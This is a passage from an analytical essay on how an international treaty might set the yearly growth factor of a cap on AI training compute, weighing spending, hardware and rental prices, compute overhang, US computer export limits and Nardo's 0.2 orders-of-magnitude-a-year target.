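The first ambiguity is whether constant spending is adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is in constant 2025 dollars, and without the inflation adjustment the gain is 45%. At these rates, a budget fixed in nominal dollars permits 41-fold growth in compute over ten years, and one that rises with consumer prices permits 54-fold.

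The difference between buying hardware and using it is larger. The baseline run needs $6.6 billion of hardware, but the developer still has the chips afterwards. If they lose their value evenly over four years, 100 days of training uses up about $450 million, close to Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million for Grok 4. Training for 200 days on the same chips would double both the compute and the value used up, without any new purchase. A limit on hardware purchases would therefore permit the longer run, but a limit on the value used up would not.

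Rental prices give a third figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026 and were advertised at $3.53. Renting 145,000 of them for 100 days at the lower price would cost about $950 million, roughly twice the loss in value. Rent also covers electricity, cooling, buildings and the owner's profit, whereas Our World in Data and Epoch AI's latest series count only the purchase price.

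A chip's purchase price can be measured in two ways. Epoch AI's latest series uses the price of the chip module alone. Another Epoch AI comparison divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so it also includes the server's other processors, memory and connections. The two measures can diverge when those parts become more expensive.

A treaty would also have to define whose spending stays constant. If the limit applies to a company's total spending, the company can still move money from other uses to its largest run. A developer that uses a tenth of its compute for that run could in principle make it ten times larger without increasing the total. A country could also concentrate its compute without spending more. Berg and Ho estimate that merging US computing resources into one project would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. At a permitted growth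 factor of 1.35 per year, an increase of that size would take about five years.

Finally, spending could be held constant as a share of GDP. If nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, this raises the nominal growth factor only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.52. The choice of share matters more, because a GDP share works as a cap only if it starts near what developers already spend. Berg and Ho calculate that the Apollo programme's peak share of US GDP, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year today. They find that a national project spending this much could train a model with 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 400 times the baseline used here.

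### A year of rising prices

In 2026 many buyers got less for their money. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that the increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including the Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) attributes the increases to memory prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026.

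If a system costs 15% more and performs the same, a fixed budget buys 1/1.15 as much compute, which gives a growth factor of 0.87. The largest permitted run would shrink from 5×10^26 to about 4.3×10^26 FLOP. New chips can offset this. If price-performance would have improved by a factor of 1.49 at stable prices, a 15% price rise lowers the growth factor to 1.30. If it would have improved by a factor of 1.35, the same price rise lowers the growth factor to 1.17.

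Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing, cites Morgan Stanley estimates of about $7.8 million for a next-generation Vera Rubin rack and $3.99 million for the current GB300 rack. At those prices, the new rack would have to do almost twice as much work to keep price-performance constant, and 2.9 times as much to match the 49% trend in a single year.

Rental prices rose faster still. SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. If a regulator had based the cap on this price, the factor for those five months would have been 0.72. Taking EconoTimes' $2.74 as the October 2026 price gives a factor of 0.62 for the full year, but the two sources measure different kinds of transactions, so 0.62 is only a rough estimate. The cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly prices from 1 October by 17% for the H100 and 21% for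 the newer B300, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Those increases alone imply factors of 0.86 and 0.83.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares advertised prices in October 2024 and November 2026 for chips of different ages. The median for chips released in 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, which may partly reflect a change in the mix of chips on offer. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A regulator could therefore get a shrinking or a growing cap from the same market, depending on which chips it included.

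There also seems to be little reason for a cap to shrink in such a year. Existing chips work as well as before, and the higher prices mostly reflect demand for using AI. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation and teams of AI agents as major causes of the shortage. Under a cap tied to current prices, developers would have to train smaller models because more people were making AI videos. If demand then collapsed and chips became cheap, the cap would loosen quickly.

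A factor fixed in advance from a ten-year average would avoid this and seems the more sensible version of the anchor. The average would need better price data than Epoch AI's series currently provides. That series ends in 2025 and lists a single price for most chips for as long as they are sold, so it would not show a price increase on an existing chip.

### What the largest permitted run would cost

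The hardware trend can also help judge caps based on other anchors. Dividing a cap's yearly growth factor by the yearly growth factor of price-performance gives the factor by which the cost of the largest permitted run changes each year.

If price-performance rises by a factor of 1.35 a year, a cap of 1.58 lets the cost of the largest run rise by 17% a year, since 1.58/1.35 is 1.17. Under a cap of 1.2, the cost has to fall by 11% a year. The table shows the yearly change in cost for three caps and three rates of hardware improvement, and the cost after ten years, starting from the $490 million that Grok 4 cost.

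| Cap (g) | Hardware gains of 1.26 a year | Hardware gains of 1.35 a year | Hardware gains of 1.49 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −5%; $300 million | −11%; $150 million | −19%; $56 million |
| 1.58 | +25%; $4.7 billion | +17%; $2.4 billion | +6%; $0.9 billion |
| 2.12 (half of a 4.5-fold trend) | +68%; $89 billion | +57%; $45 billion | +42%; $17 billion |

Under the strictest cap, the largest legal run becomes affordable to many more organisations. An organisation still able to spend $490 million after ten years could afford a training run 3.2 times the legal limit if hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, and 8.7 times the limit if it improves by a factor of 1.49. Under a cap of 1.58, $490 million would not pay for the largest legal run.

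The cap that would keep the cost of the largest run constant is uncertain because the hardware trend is uncertain. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is a gain of 66% a year, and at that rate the largest run would cost 5% less each year even under a cap of 1.58. If systems instead cost 15% more in a given year and do not improve, a cap of 1.2 lets the cost of the largest run rise by 38%.

### Whether a cap should keep up with hardware

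Some people conclude that a cap should grow at least as fast as hardware improves. They worry about compute overhang, meaning existing hardware that someone could use for a much larger training run than anyone has done or is allowed to do. The overhang grows every year that a cap lags behind hardware, and it also grows during a pause if companies keep building chips.

In a comment on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 online post that proposed a yearly cap of 1.58, a reader recommended a limit slightly faster than Moore's law. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.41 per year. The reader argued that if AI training grew only as fast as computing in general, the large gap between them would remain, and someone could rush ahead and build a model much better than any other. The reader preferred to slow growth from its rate at the time while still closing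 the gap gradually.

The cost calculation supports part of this argument. When the cap grows more slowly than price-performance, breaking it becomes cheaper each year, and more people can afford to do it. A company or government that has kept to the rules may then face a rival with a model several times as large as its own, and nobody will have experience with models of intermediate size.

Matching the hardware trend would not get rid of the overhang, though, because most of it comes from money that developers would have spent without a cap. If an uncapped developer increased its training compute 4.5-fold a year, its largest run after five years would be about 740 times the legal limit under a cap of 1.2, about 410 times under a cap of 1.35, and nearly 190 times under a cap of 1.58. In all three cases, a rich developer could gain a huge lead by breaking the rules, provided it had been able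 to acquire the chips.

Price-performance is also the wrong measure of how fast the total amount of hardware grows, because the industry sells more chips each year as well as better ones. If chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), only a cap of about 2.5 would keep the largest permitted training run at a constant fraction of the world's AI computing. Applied consistently, the overhang argument therefore supports a cap of about 2.5 for now, rather than 1.35 or 1.41. That cap would permit 57% of the growth in a fivefold yearly trend, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reader expected AI's growth to slow eventually to that of computing in general, but conceded that AI systems that help design and make chips could speed up the general rate too.

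Another reader replied that it may be easier to prevent people from exploiting an overhang than to solve alignment very quickly, alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and it may not be much more than developers already use. In that case, a fast-growing cap would avoid an overhang by letting developers legally build the dangerous system within a few years.

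The cap is harder to police when inspectors have to find smaller amounts of hardware. The baseline run needs about $6.6 billion of hardware today. If price-performance rises by a factor of 1.35 a year and the cap by 1.2, the largest legal run will need about $2 billion of hardware after ten years and $620 million after twenty. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and they would probably notice if an unauthorized buyer ordered $2 billion worth. If price-performance instead rises by a factor of 1.49 a year, the largest legal run will need about $760 million of hardware after ten years and $87 million after twenty, which would be much harder for inspectors to find.

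The reply is therefore convincing for roughly the first decade, if governments can track large purchases of chips from the start. It is weaker if developers learn to train a single model across many small sites, a risk another commenter raised. Inspectors would then have to track the chips themselves rather than look only for large data centres.

A higher growth factor also prevents some violations only by making the runs legal. A run of 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the baseline, becomes legal after about five years under a cap that grows by a factor of 1.58 a year, and after more than twelve under one that grows by 1.2. Until the run is legal, it would cost a violator the same under either cap. The faster cap is safer only if five years of gradual legal growth leave developers well prepared for a model trained with that much compute. If they need ten years, the slower cap is better despite the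 larger overhang, as long as someone enforces it.

### US limits on computer exports

The United States once required licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries including China, India and Russia. The threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rose with the market.

| Rule published | Speed limit without a licence, civilian buyers | Yearly factor since the previous row |
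|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.29 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 3.1 |

Over the whole period, the limit grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. The limit for military buyers, which started at 2,000 MTOPS, grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. The government also raised the limits in 1999, then raised them to 28,000 MTOPS in late 2000 and to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001.

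The official reasons were nearly always about the market. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) stated that the government expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) then cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry", and the Federal Register (2002) cited the "widespread availability of computers". *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, explained that limits on mass-market computers are difficult to enforce, so the government tried to set its limits just above what foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere.

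This resembles the overhang argument, and there was evidence for it. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that people had linked unrestricted computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. A cap on training compute would not have this particular gap, because it counts the whole cluster's operations.

But the government also raised the limit faster than the market required. It justified the 2002 increase with an industry forecast that many companies would soon sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies named was making such a machine. The government had not properly assessed the military risks, and defence officials told GAO that the market had driven the choice of limit.

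The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, had not agreed to the increase and kept their limit at 28,000. They also raised it to 190,000 in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

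## The 2023 target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

The US raised its export limits in jumps as the computer market changed, but a cap can also follow a timetable set decades ahead. Cleo Nardo proposed such a timetable on the online forum LessWrong in March 2023. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* calls on humanity to keep growth in the compute used in AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 to 2050. That is a growth factor of 1.58, or 58% a year, which compounds to a millionfold increase over 30 years. Nardo credits the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

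Nardo estimated that the compute used in large training runs was growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, so the target was 40% of the trend on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI now reports fivefold yearly growth, or about 0.7 OOM, and the target is a little under 30% of that.

### The schedule

The limit follows from one line:

log10 of the largest permitted run = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10^24 FLOP, which Nardo estimated from an Epoch AI chart as roughly the compute used in the largest training runs of 2022. The table compares this schedule with the same growth factor restarted from 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026.

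| Start of year | Nardo's schedule | Same factor, restarted at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10^24 FLOP | |
| 2027 | 10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| 2032 | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^27 FLOP |
| 2037 | 10^27 FLOP | 5×10^28 FLOP |
| 2050 | 4×10^29 FLOP | 2×10^31 FLOP |

The restarted cap always permits runs 50 times as large as Nardo's schedule does. Nardo's schedule would need a growth factor of 2.34 instead of 1.58 to rise from 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2027 to the restarted cap's 5×10^28 ten years later. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to spend at least as much time on the baseline as on the choice between 1.58 and 2. The growth factor matters more only in the long run. A cap that doubled every year from 10^25 FLOP would take about 17 years to overtake the restarted one.

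OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Nardo's post. At Nardo's estimate of 2.8×10^25 FLOP, the schedule would have allowed it on 29 March 2029. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the date would be August 2028. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4, would be allowed in about mid-2035. These dates assume that the limit rises continuously, but Nardo's table gives one limit per calendar year. The limit for 2029 is 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 at Nardo's estimate would not be allowed until January 2030.

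The schedule is stricter than Nardo's description of it as an effective moratorium until 2029 on models exceeding GPT-4. GPT-4 was about 16 times over the limit on the day of the post, so the schedule also ruled out much smaller models. As worded, it also bans the existence of any model above the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 as well as postpone a successor.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models of at least 10^25 FLOP, a size that the schedule first permits in 2027. They came from about a dozen developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, five years ahead of the schedule. The projection may be too high, because Kaplan said that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below this size.

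### The backdated baseline

Nardo chose 1 January 2022 as the starting date to remove a reward for stalling. Because the date is fixed and in the past, delaying a deal does not change the limits. If the baseline were instead the largest run on the day negotiators reached a deal, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by dragging out the talks. For example, if the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year without a cap, while the limit would have grown 1.58-fold under one, each year of delay would make every later limit 2.8 times as large.

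This works only if everyone believes the date will hold. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* thought the ceiling had to start at the current level. Otherwise, every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. Developers already past the limit would also have a reason to refuse, because a company that has trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP could not repeat the run until 2035.

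Another commenter pointed out that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though the treaty let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The first commenter replied that those powers could threaten other countries with embargo or invasion, whereas GPT-4 did not let OpenAI enforce a monopoly. Several countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway. Nardo answered that the post proposes a target and leaves the policy open, as the climate target did.

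That answer does not resolve the objection, because the main developers cannot coordinate around a target they would never accept. The problem has also grown since 2023. Returning to the schedule at the end of 2026 would require cutting the largest new runs to a fiftieth of the illustrative baseline.

If the baseline were set just before governments announced the talks, nobody would gain by delaying during the talks or have to give up years of growth. Developers who expected an announcement could still rush to finish a large run first, but only once.

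### Past growth and hardware as grounds

Nardo gives no specific justification for the number, so that people with different reasons can support it. But the post does contain three possible reasons. One is that training compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before AlexNet, an image-recognition model whose success in 2012 helped start the current era of AI.

The measured rate was probably a little lower than the target. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a trend to 19 models from 1952 to 2010 and found a doubling time of 21.3 months, with an interval from 17 to 29. The paper reports this as 0.2 OOM a year, but the unrounded figure is 0.17, a growth factor of 1.48 (interval 1.33 to 1.63). The abstract gives the doubling time as 20 months and the conclusion gives it as 18, which matches the target. Starting from 10^24 FLOP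 in 2022, a yearly growth factor of 1.48 leads to about 6×10^28 FLOP in 2050, a seventh of what the schedule permits.

It is also unclear why growth in that period should be a guide to safe growth now. The trend line reaches only 2×10^14 FLOP by 2010, and nobody had to worry about losing control of models trained with so little compute. The same growth rate may be dangerous for models trained with a trillion times as much.

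Nardo also compares the target with hardware trends. Moore's law implies a factor of 1.41 a year. Koomey's law, which describes the operations a computer performs per unit of energy, implied 1.56 until 2000 and has implied about 1.31 since. The target of 1.58 is slightly faster than any of these, and Nardo states no rule for deriving it from Moore's law. Nardo added the comparison after a commenter asked about compute overhang, so it looks more like a reply to an objection than the source of the number.

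The two grounds also overlap, so someone persuaded by both has counted much of the same evidence twice. Sevilla and colleagues note that growth before 2010 roughly matched Moore's law, as one would expect if researchers kept buying better computers on similar budgets.

### How fast society can absorb AI

Nardo's remaining argument for the target is that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little economic benefit. This estimate is rough and rests on how long other changes take. People change jobs every five to ten years, a degree takes three to six, and large government projects take two to ten. GPT-4 was released to the public in Microsoft's Bing about three months after ChatGPT. By Nardo's reasoning, it could have arrived between 2028 and 2033 with the same economic benefit. A companion post, *AI Summer Harvest*, compares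 the labs to farmers, who gain nothing by sowing faster than they can harvest.

To turn this into a growth factor, one also has to decide how much more compute makes a new shock. If each shock takes S times as much compute as the last and society needs T years to absorb it, then

g = S^(1/T)

| Extra compute per shock (S) | Five years to adapt | Ten years to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.25 | 1.12 |
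| 10 times | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 100 times | 2.51 | 1.58 |

Nardo gives a range for T but no value for S. A tenfold step every five years or a hundredfold step every ten gives the target, but other plausible combinations give yearly growth factors from 1.12 to 2.5. GPT-4 used about 90 times as much compute as GPT-3. If a step of that size counts as one shock, the target is at the strict end of the resulting range.

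Older technologies took longer to absorb. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an account in which electrification transformed the US economy about fifty years after Edison's experiments in the 1870s. Allowing one hundredfold step in compute every fifty years would mean a yearly growth factor of only 1.10. But the same history weakens the case for a cap. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, interrupted mainly by the Depression and the Second World War, even as electricity, engines and computers arrived. Slow adoption seems to have spread out their effects without anyone limiting the inventions.

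Critics of Nardo's argument said that the effects of GPT-4 would unfold over the same years as those of ChatGPT, and that companies that started late would skip the older model, much as developing countries skipped landlines. Nardo replied that two models in quick succession would push more people out of their jobs at once, and guessed that ChatGPT would cause a 10% reallocation of labour and GPT-4 another 4%.

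A problem with this reply is that if companies adopt AI too slowly for an early GPT-4 to bring extra benefits, they should also be too slow for it to cause much extra unemployment. The argument may still hold for harms that don't depend on companies, such as fraud and disinformation, but then five to ten years is no longer the relevant timescale.

### Agreeing on a number without agreeing on the reason

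Nardo modelled the target on the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, which also has a disputed basis. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C goal to 1975 and 1977 papers by the economist William Nordhaus. He argued that warming much above 2°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years, but admitted that his way of setting the standard was "deeply unsatisfactory". Others later defended 2°C as the edge of catastrophe or as the best balance of costs and benefits, although Nordhaus himself later calculated that the best balance was at about 3.5°C.

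Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that neither defence singles out 2°C. They see it as a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Many European cities, for example, have a speed limit of 50 km/h rather than 47 or 53, and drivers don't need a theory of why 50 is right. On this view, Nardo's refusal to pick a justification is reasonable.

The EU adopted a 2°C limit on warming in 1996 and the G8 recognised it in 2009, but the Copenhagen summit that year ended without binding emissions cuts, and Jaeger and Jaeger expected warming to pass 2°C this century. A focal point is enough when everyone wants to keep to it, but an AI developer may gain by exceeding a limit on compute growth while its competitors obey, so the limit would also need enforcement. Nardo accepts this and calls the 2°C target a first step towards coordination.

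The target of 0.2 OOM a year has some weaknesses as a focal point. Jaeger and Jaeger prefer a temperature limit alone to one combined with a rate of warming per decade, and Nardo's target is only a rate. Its one-sentence statement omits the baseline and is intentionally vague about what to measure, so two governments could endorse it in good faith with limits that differ by a factor of 50. The unit is also a problem. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested "50%" as easier for non-specialists, and in the same sentence misquoted the target as ".002 OOMs". Growth of 50% a year would also be closer to the measured rate before 2010.

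There is a little evidence that people who otherwise disagree can accept this number. A commenter on *AI Summer Harvest* doubted the value of buying time and opposed freezing AI at its current level, but still thought a limit of about 0.2 OOM a year sounded sensible. The commenter did worry that a fixed slow rate might take too long to reach transformative AI. But nobody in the exchange mentioned the 2022 baseline, which would have imposed a freeze much like the one the commenter opposed.

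Supporters with different reasons would also want to revise the number in different directions. If chips improved faster, someone who cares about hardware would raise it, while someone persuaded by the history of electrification would lower it. A treaty could fix the revision procedure in advance, but the negotiators would then have to discuss the reasons after all.

### Adjusting the limit for better methods

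Nardo suggests limiting a model's "effective training footprint", which includes all the compute used since the model's random starting state. A model built on an existing one therefore inherits that model's footprint, and if a developer combines several models, their footprints add up. Like effective compute, the footprint also accounts for better methods. If a method divides the compute needed for a given test score by r, it multiplies the footprint of every model that uses it by r.

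For example, a run of 4×10^24 FLOP fits under the schedule's 2026 limit of 6.3×10^24. But if the run uses a new method that halves the compute needed, it counts as 8×10^24 FLOP and, according to Nardo's year-by-year table, has to wait until 2027.

Over several years, the adjustment makes the cap stricter. If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given capability each year from 2022, which is slower than most estimates, a developer could match GPT-4 by late 2024 under a limit on plain compute, but nobody could match it until 2029 under the adjusted limit, whatever methods they found. The adjusted limit fits the absorption argument better because people have to adapt to what models can do, rather than to how much compute trained them.

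Measuring r is difficult. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed limiting the yearly rise in average performance across a basket of leading benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, instead of limiting compute. This would also capture gains from fine-tuning. Nardo compared the idea to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, but preferred to keep the limit on compute and adjust it using the benchmarks.

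Nardo did not work out the details, but a regulator could choose a reference score on the basket, estimate each year how much compute developers need to reach it, and divide the plain limit by the improvement. As with any cap on effective compute, the plain limit would shrink in a year when methods improved by a factor of more than 1.58.

The commenter who proposed the basket soon noticed that developers could move into fields it did not cover, and suggested testing large language models on each new field and holding specialised models to a similar level at first. The commenter also thought that developers would have no incentive to cheat if journals refused to publish results above the limit. That seems too optimistic, because a company can profit from a model without publishing anything, and under a cap it would gain by making its methods look less efficient than they are.

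Epoch AI's experience suggests how precise such a basket could be. It uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose little. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about 20 months of growth under the target. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. A regulator could cancel some of these errors by averaging over many models, but not an error that affected all new models alike.

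## A target date for reaching a given scale

Nardo's target fixed a growth rate, and the size of the largest run in 2050 followed from it. Negotiators could also work in the other direction. They would choose a size of run, decide the earliest date on which anyone may train it, and calculate the growth factor that leads there from the baseline. That only requires solving the growth rule for g:

g = (C_target / C0)^(1/T)

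C_target is the chosen size and T is the number of years from the baseline date to the target date.

A target of 2×10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI judged in 2024 to be feasible by 2030, is 400 times the illustrative baseline of 5×10^26 FLOP. If nobody may reach it before the end of 2040, T is 14 and the permitted yearly growth factor is the 14th root of 400, or about 1.53. If compute instead grew 4.5-fold a year, developers would reach the target in about four years. The table also shows the factors for targets ten times smaller and ten times larger.

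| Earliest date (end of year) | 2×10^28 FLOP | 2×10^29 FLOP | 2×10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1.51 | 1.95 | 2.51 |
| 2040 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| 2050 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

A tenfold error in the target scale changes the yearly growth factor for a 2040 target date by only 18%, because the error is spread over 14 years. The change is 29% for 2035 and 10% for 2050. A tenfold error in the baseline has the same effect in the opposite direction. Moving the date from 2040 to 2035 raises the factor by 27%, which is more than a tenfold larger target would raise it.

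Such errors have little effect on the factor but a large effect on the date. Suppose a government adopts 1.53 to prevent a dangerous run before the end of 2040, and the dangerous size turns out to be only 2×10^28 FLOP. Developers could then legally train a model of that size in the summer of 2035, more than five years early. Under the 1.28 cap for 2050, the same mistake would let them do so about nine years early.

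A late start also lowers the permitted growth factor. If the largest runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year while governments negotiate for two years, growth over the remaining twelve years has to be capped at a factor of 1.28 a year instead of 1.53.

The formula also gives the dates when caps based on other anchors would permit 2×10^29 FLOP. A cap set at half of a 4.5-fold trend permits it at the end of 2034. A cap based on constant spending permits it at the end of 2041 if hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, and at the end of 2046 if it improves by 1.35. Nardo's factor of 1.58 permits it at the start of 2040 from the illustrative baseline, but not until mid-2048 on the original schedule.

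### Physical limits as a target

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030 if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It considered four limits: electricity, chip production, training data and latency. Latency matters because training is a long series of steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Developers can process more text in each step, but the benefit shrinks beyond a certain point.

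| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 | Growth factor that reaches it at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single US site | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP | 1.24 to 1.58 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP | 1.30 to 1.81 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP | 1.46 to 1.93 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP | 1.41 to 2.51 |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP | 1.86 to 2.39 |

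Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with about 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three. The larger run would then need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

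Growth since then has roughly kept pace with the projection. Bhatia estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP. Developers would need to increase training compute about 3.8-fold a year from that level to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

But what the electricity grid can supply in 2030 is a poor guide to what governments should allow in 2040. The limits also change as chips improve. If chips keep getting 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024, the 6-gigawatt run would need only about half a gigawatt in 2040.

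The better argument for 2×10^29 FLOP is that it exceeds GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text. A government might reasonably want to be especially careful before another jump of that size. This argument is a judgement about how abilities have grown with compute and does not depend on physical limits.

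### Human-level AI as a target

A more obvious target is the compute needed to train an AI system as capable as a person. In 2020 two researchers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to estimate it from biology. Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the human brain does. Ajeya Cotra then considered several biological estimates of the compute needed for training. The smallest was the computation a person's brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years). The largest was the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between.

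This range is far too wide to determine a cap. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the low end, yet it did not match people at every kind of task. The high end implies a growth factor of 10.5 for a target date of 2040. That is more than twice the current trend, so the cap would not restrict developers.

Later work based its estimates on data from AI models instead of biology. Epoch AI's "direct approach" uses the measured relationship between compute and a model's ability to predict text to estimate how much compute a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines such a compute requirement with projections of better methods, investment and hardware. With its default settings, it gives a high chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by around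 mid-century. It treats the compute requirement as a probability distribution, and a regulator should do the same.

Suppose a government thinks that 2×10^29 FLOP is the most likely danger point, but sees a 10% chance that 2×10^27 would be dangerous. If it wants to be 90% sure that nobody crosses the danger point before the end of 2040, it has to use the lower figure, which lowers the permitted growth factor from 1.53 to 1.10. Using a median estimate would leave an even chance that someone crosses the danger point before that date.

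A forecast of specific abilities gives a narrower target. In Whitfill and colleagues' data on OpenAI, total research compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. If that pattern holds, models that handle tasks ten times as long require about ten times as much compute, including the compute used to find better methods. If AI agents can now complete tasks that take people one working day, and a government wants to delay agents that can complete month-long tasks until the end of 2040, the target is about 20 times today's compute and the growth factor is 1.24 a year. This factor would apply to all the compute a developer uses for research and training. Whitfill and colleagues also published a web app that converts any path of compute growth into a path for the time horizon, so negotiators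 could test a schedule before adopting it.

### Choosing the date

There seems to be no established method for choosing the date. A government could forecast when developers would reach the target without a cap, and add however many years it thinks it needs. The permitted growth is then a fraction of the historical trend. For example, delaying a run from four years away to 14 means permitting 4/14 of the trend on a logarithmic scale, which gives a yearly growth factor of 4.5^(4/14), again about 1.53. The advantage over choosing a fraction such as "half" or "a quarter" directly is that the government has to explain why it needs the extra ten years.

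Forecasting AI capabilities is at least possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of ability. The best models' scores on this measure rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend gives three more increases of this size by October 2028. But the same method, applied in September 2024 just before the first reasoning models, would have underestimated progress.

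The number of extra years is harder to justify. It could be based on how long regulators need to set up inspections or how long researchers need to make the models safe, but both are uncertain and neither has to end in a round year such as 2040. A plan can also set separate dates for several scales, as *AI 2040: Plan A* does, so that a mistake about one date does not determine the whole schedule.

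### When the target is an ability

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is worrying because of what the resulting model could do, but better methods could produce an equally capable model with a smaller run. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest runs would use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, but about a million times as much effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in methods.

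Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by a factor a each year. After T years, the ability that now takes C_target needs only C_target / a^T, and the formula becomes

g = (C_target / C0)^(1/T) / a

At a = 3, the yearly factor for a 2040 target date falls from 1.53 to 0.51, so the largest permitted run has to shrink by almost half every year. By the end of 2040 it would be 4×10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The permitted run can grow only if a is smaller than the original factor, which is 1.95 for a 2035 target, 1.53 for 2040 and 1.28 for 2050.

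If the regulator instead keeps the cap at 1.53, effective compute grows 4.6-fold a year and developers reach the ability at the end of 2030. Without any cap they would reach it in the spring of 2029, so the cap would delay them by a little over a year and a half instead of the intended ten years.

A fixed limit has the same problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a draft treaty against superintelligence that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To stop effective compute from tripling every year, it would ban research into better methods, which it describes as a step that may be "controversial and normally a bad idea". The alternatives are to lower the limit or accept that the ability arrives earlier.

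### How fast methods improve

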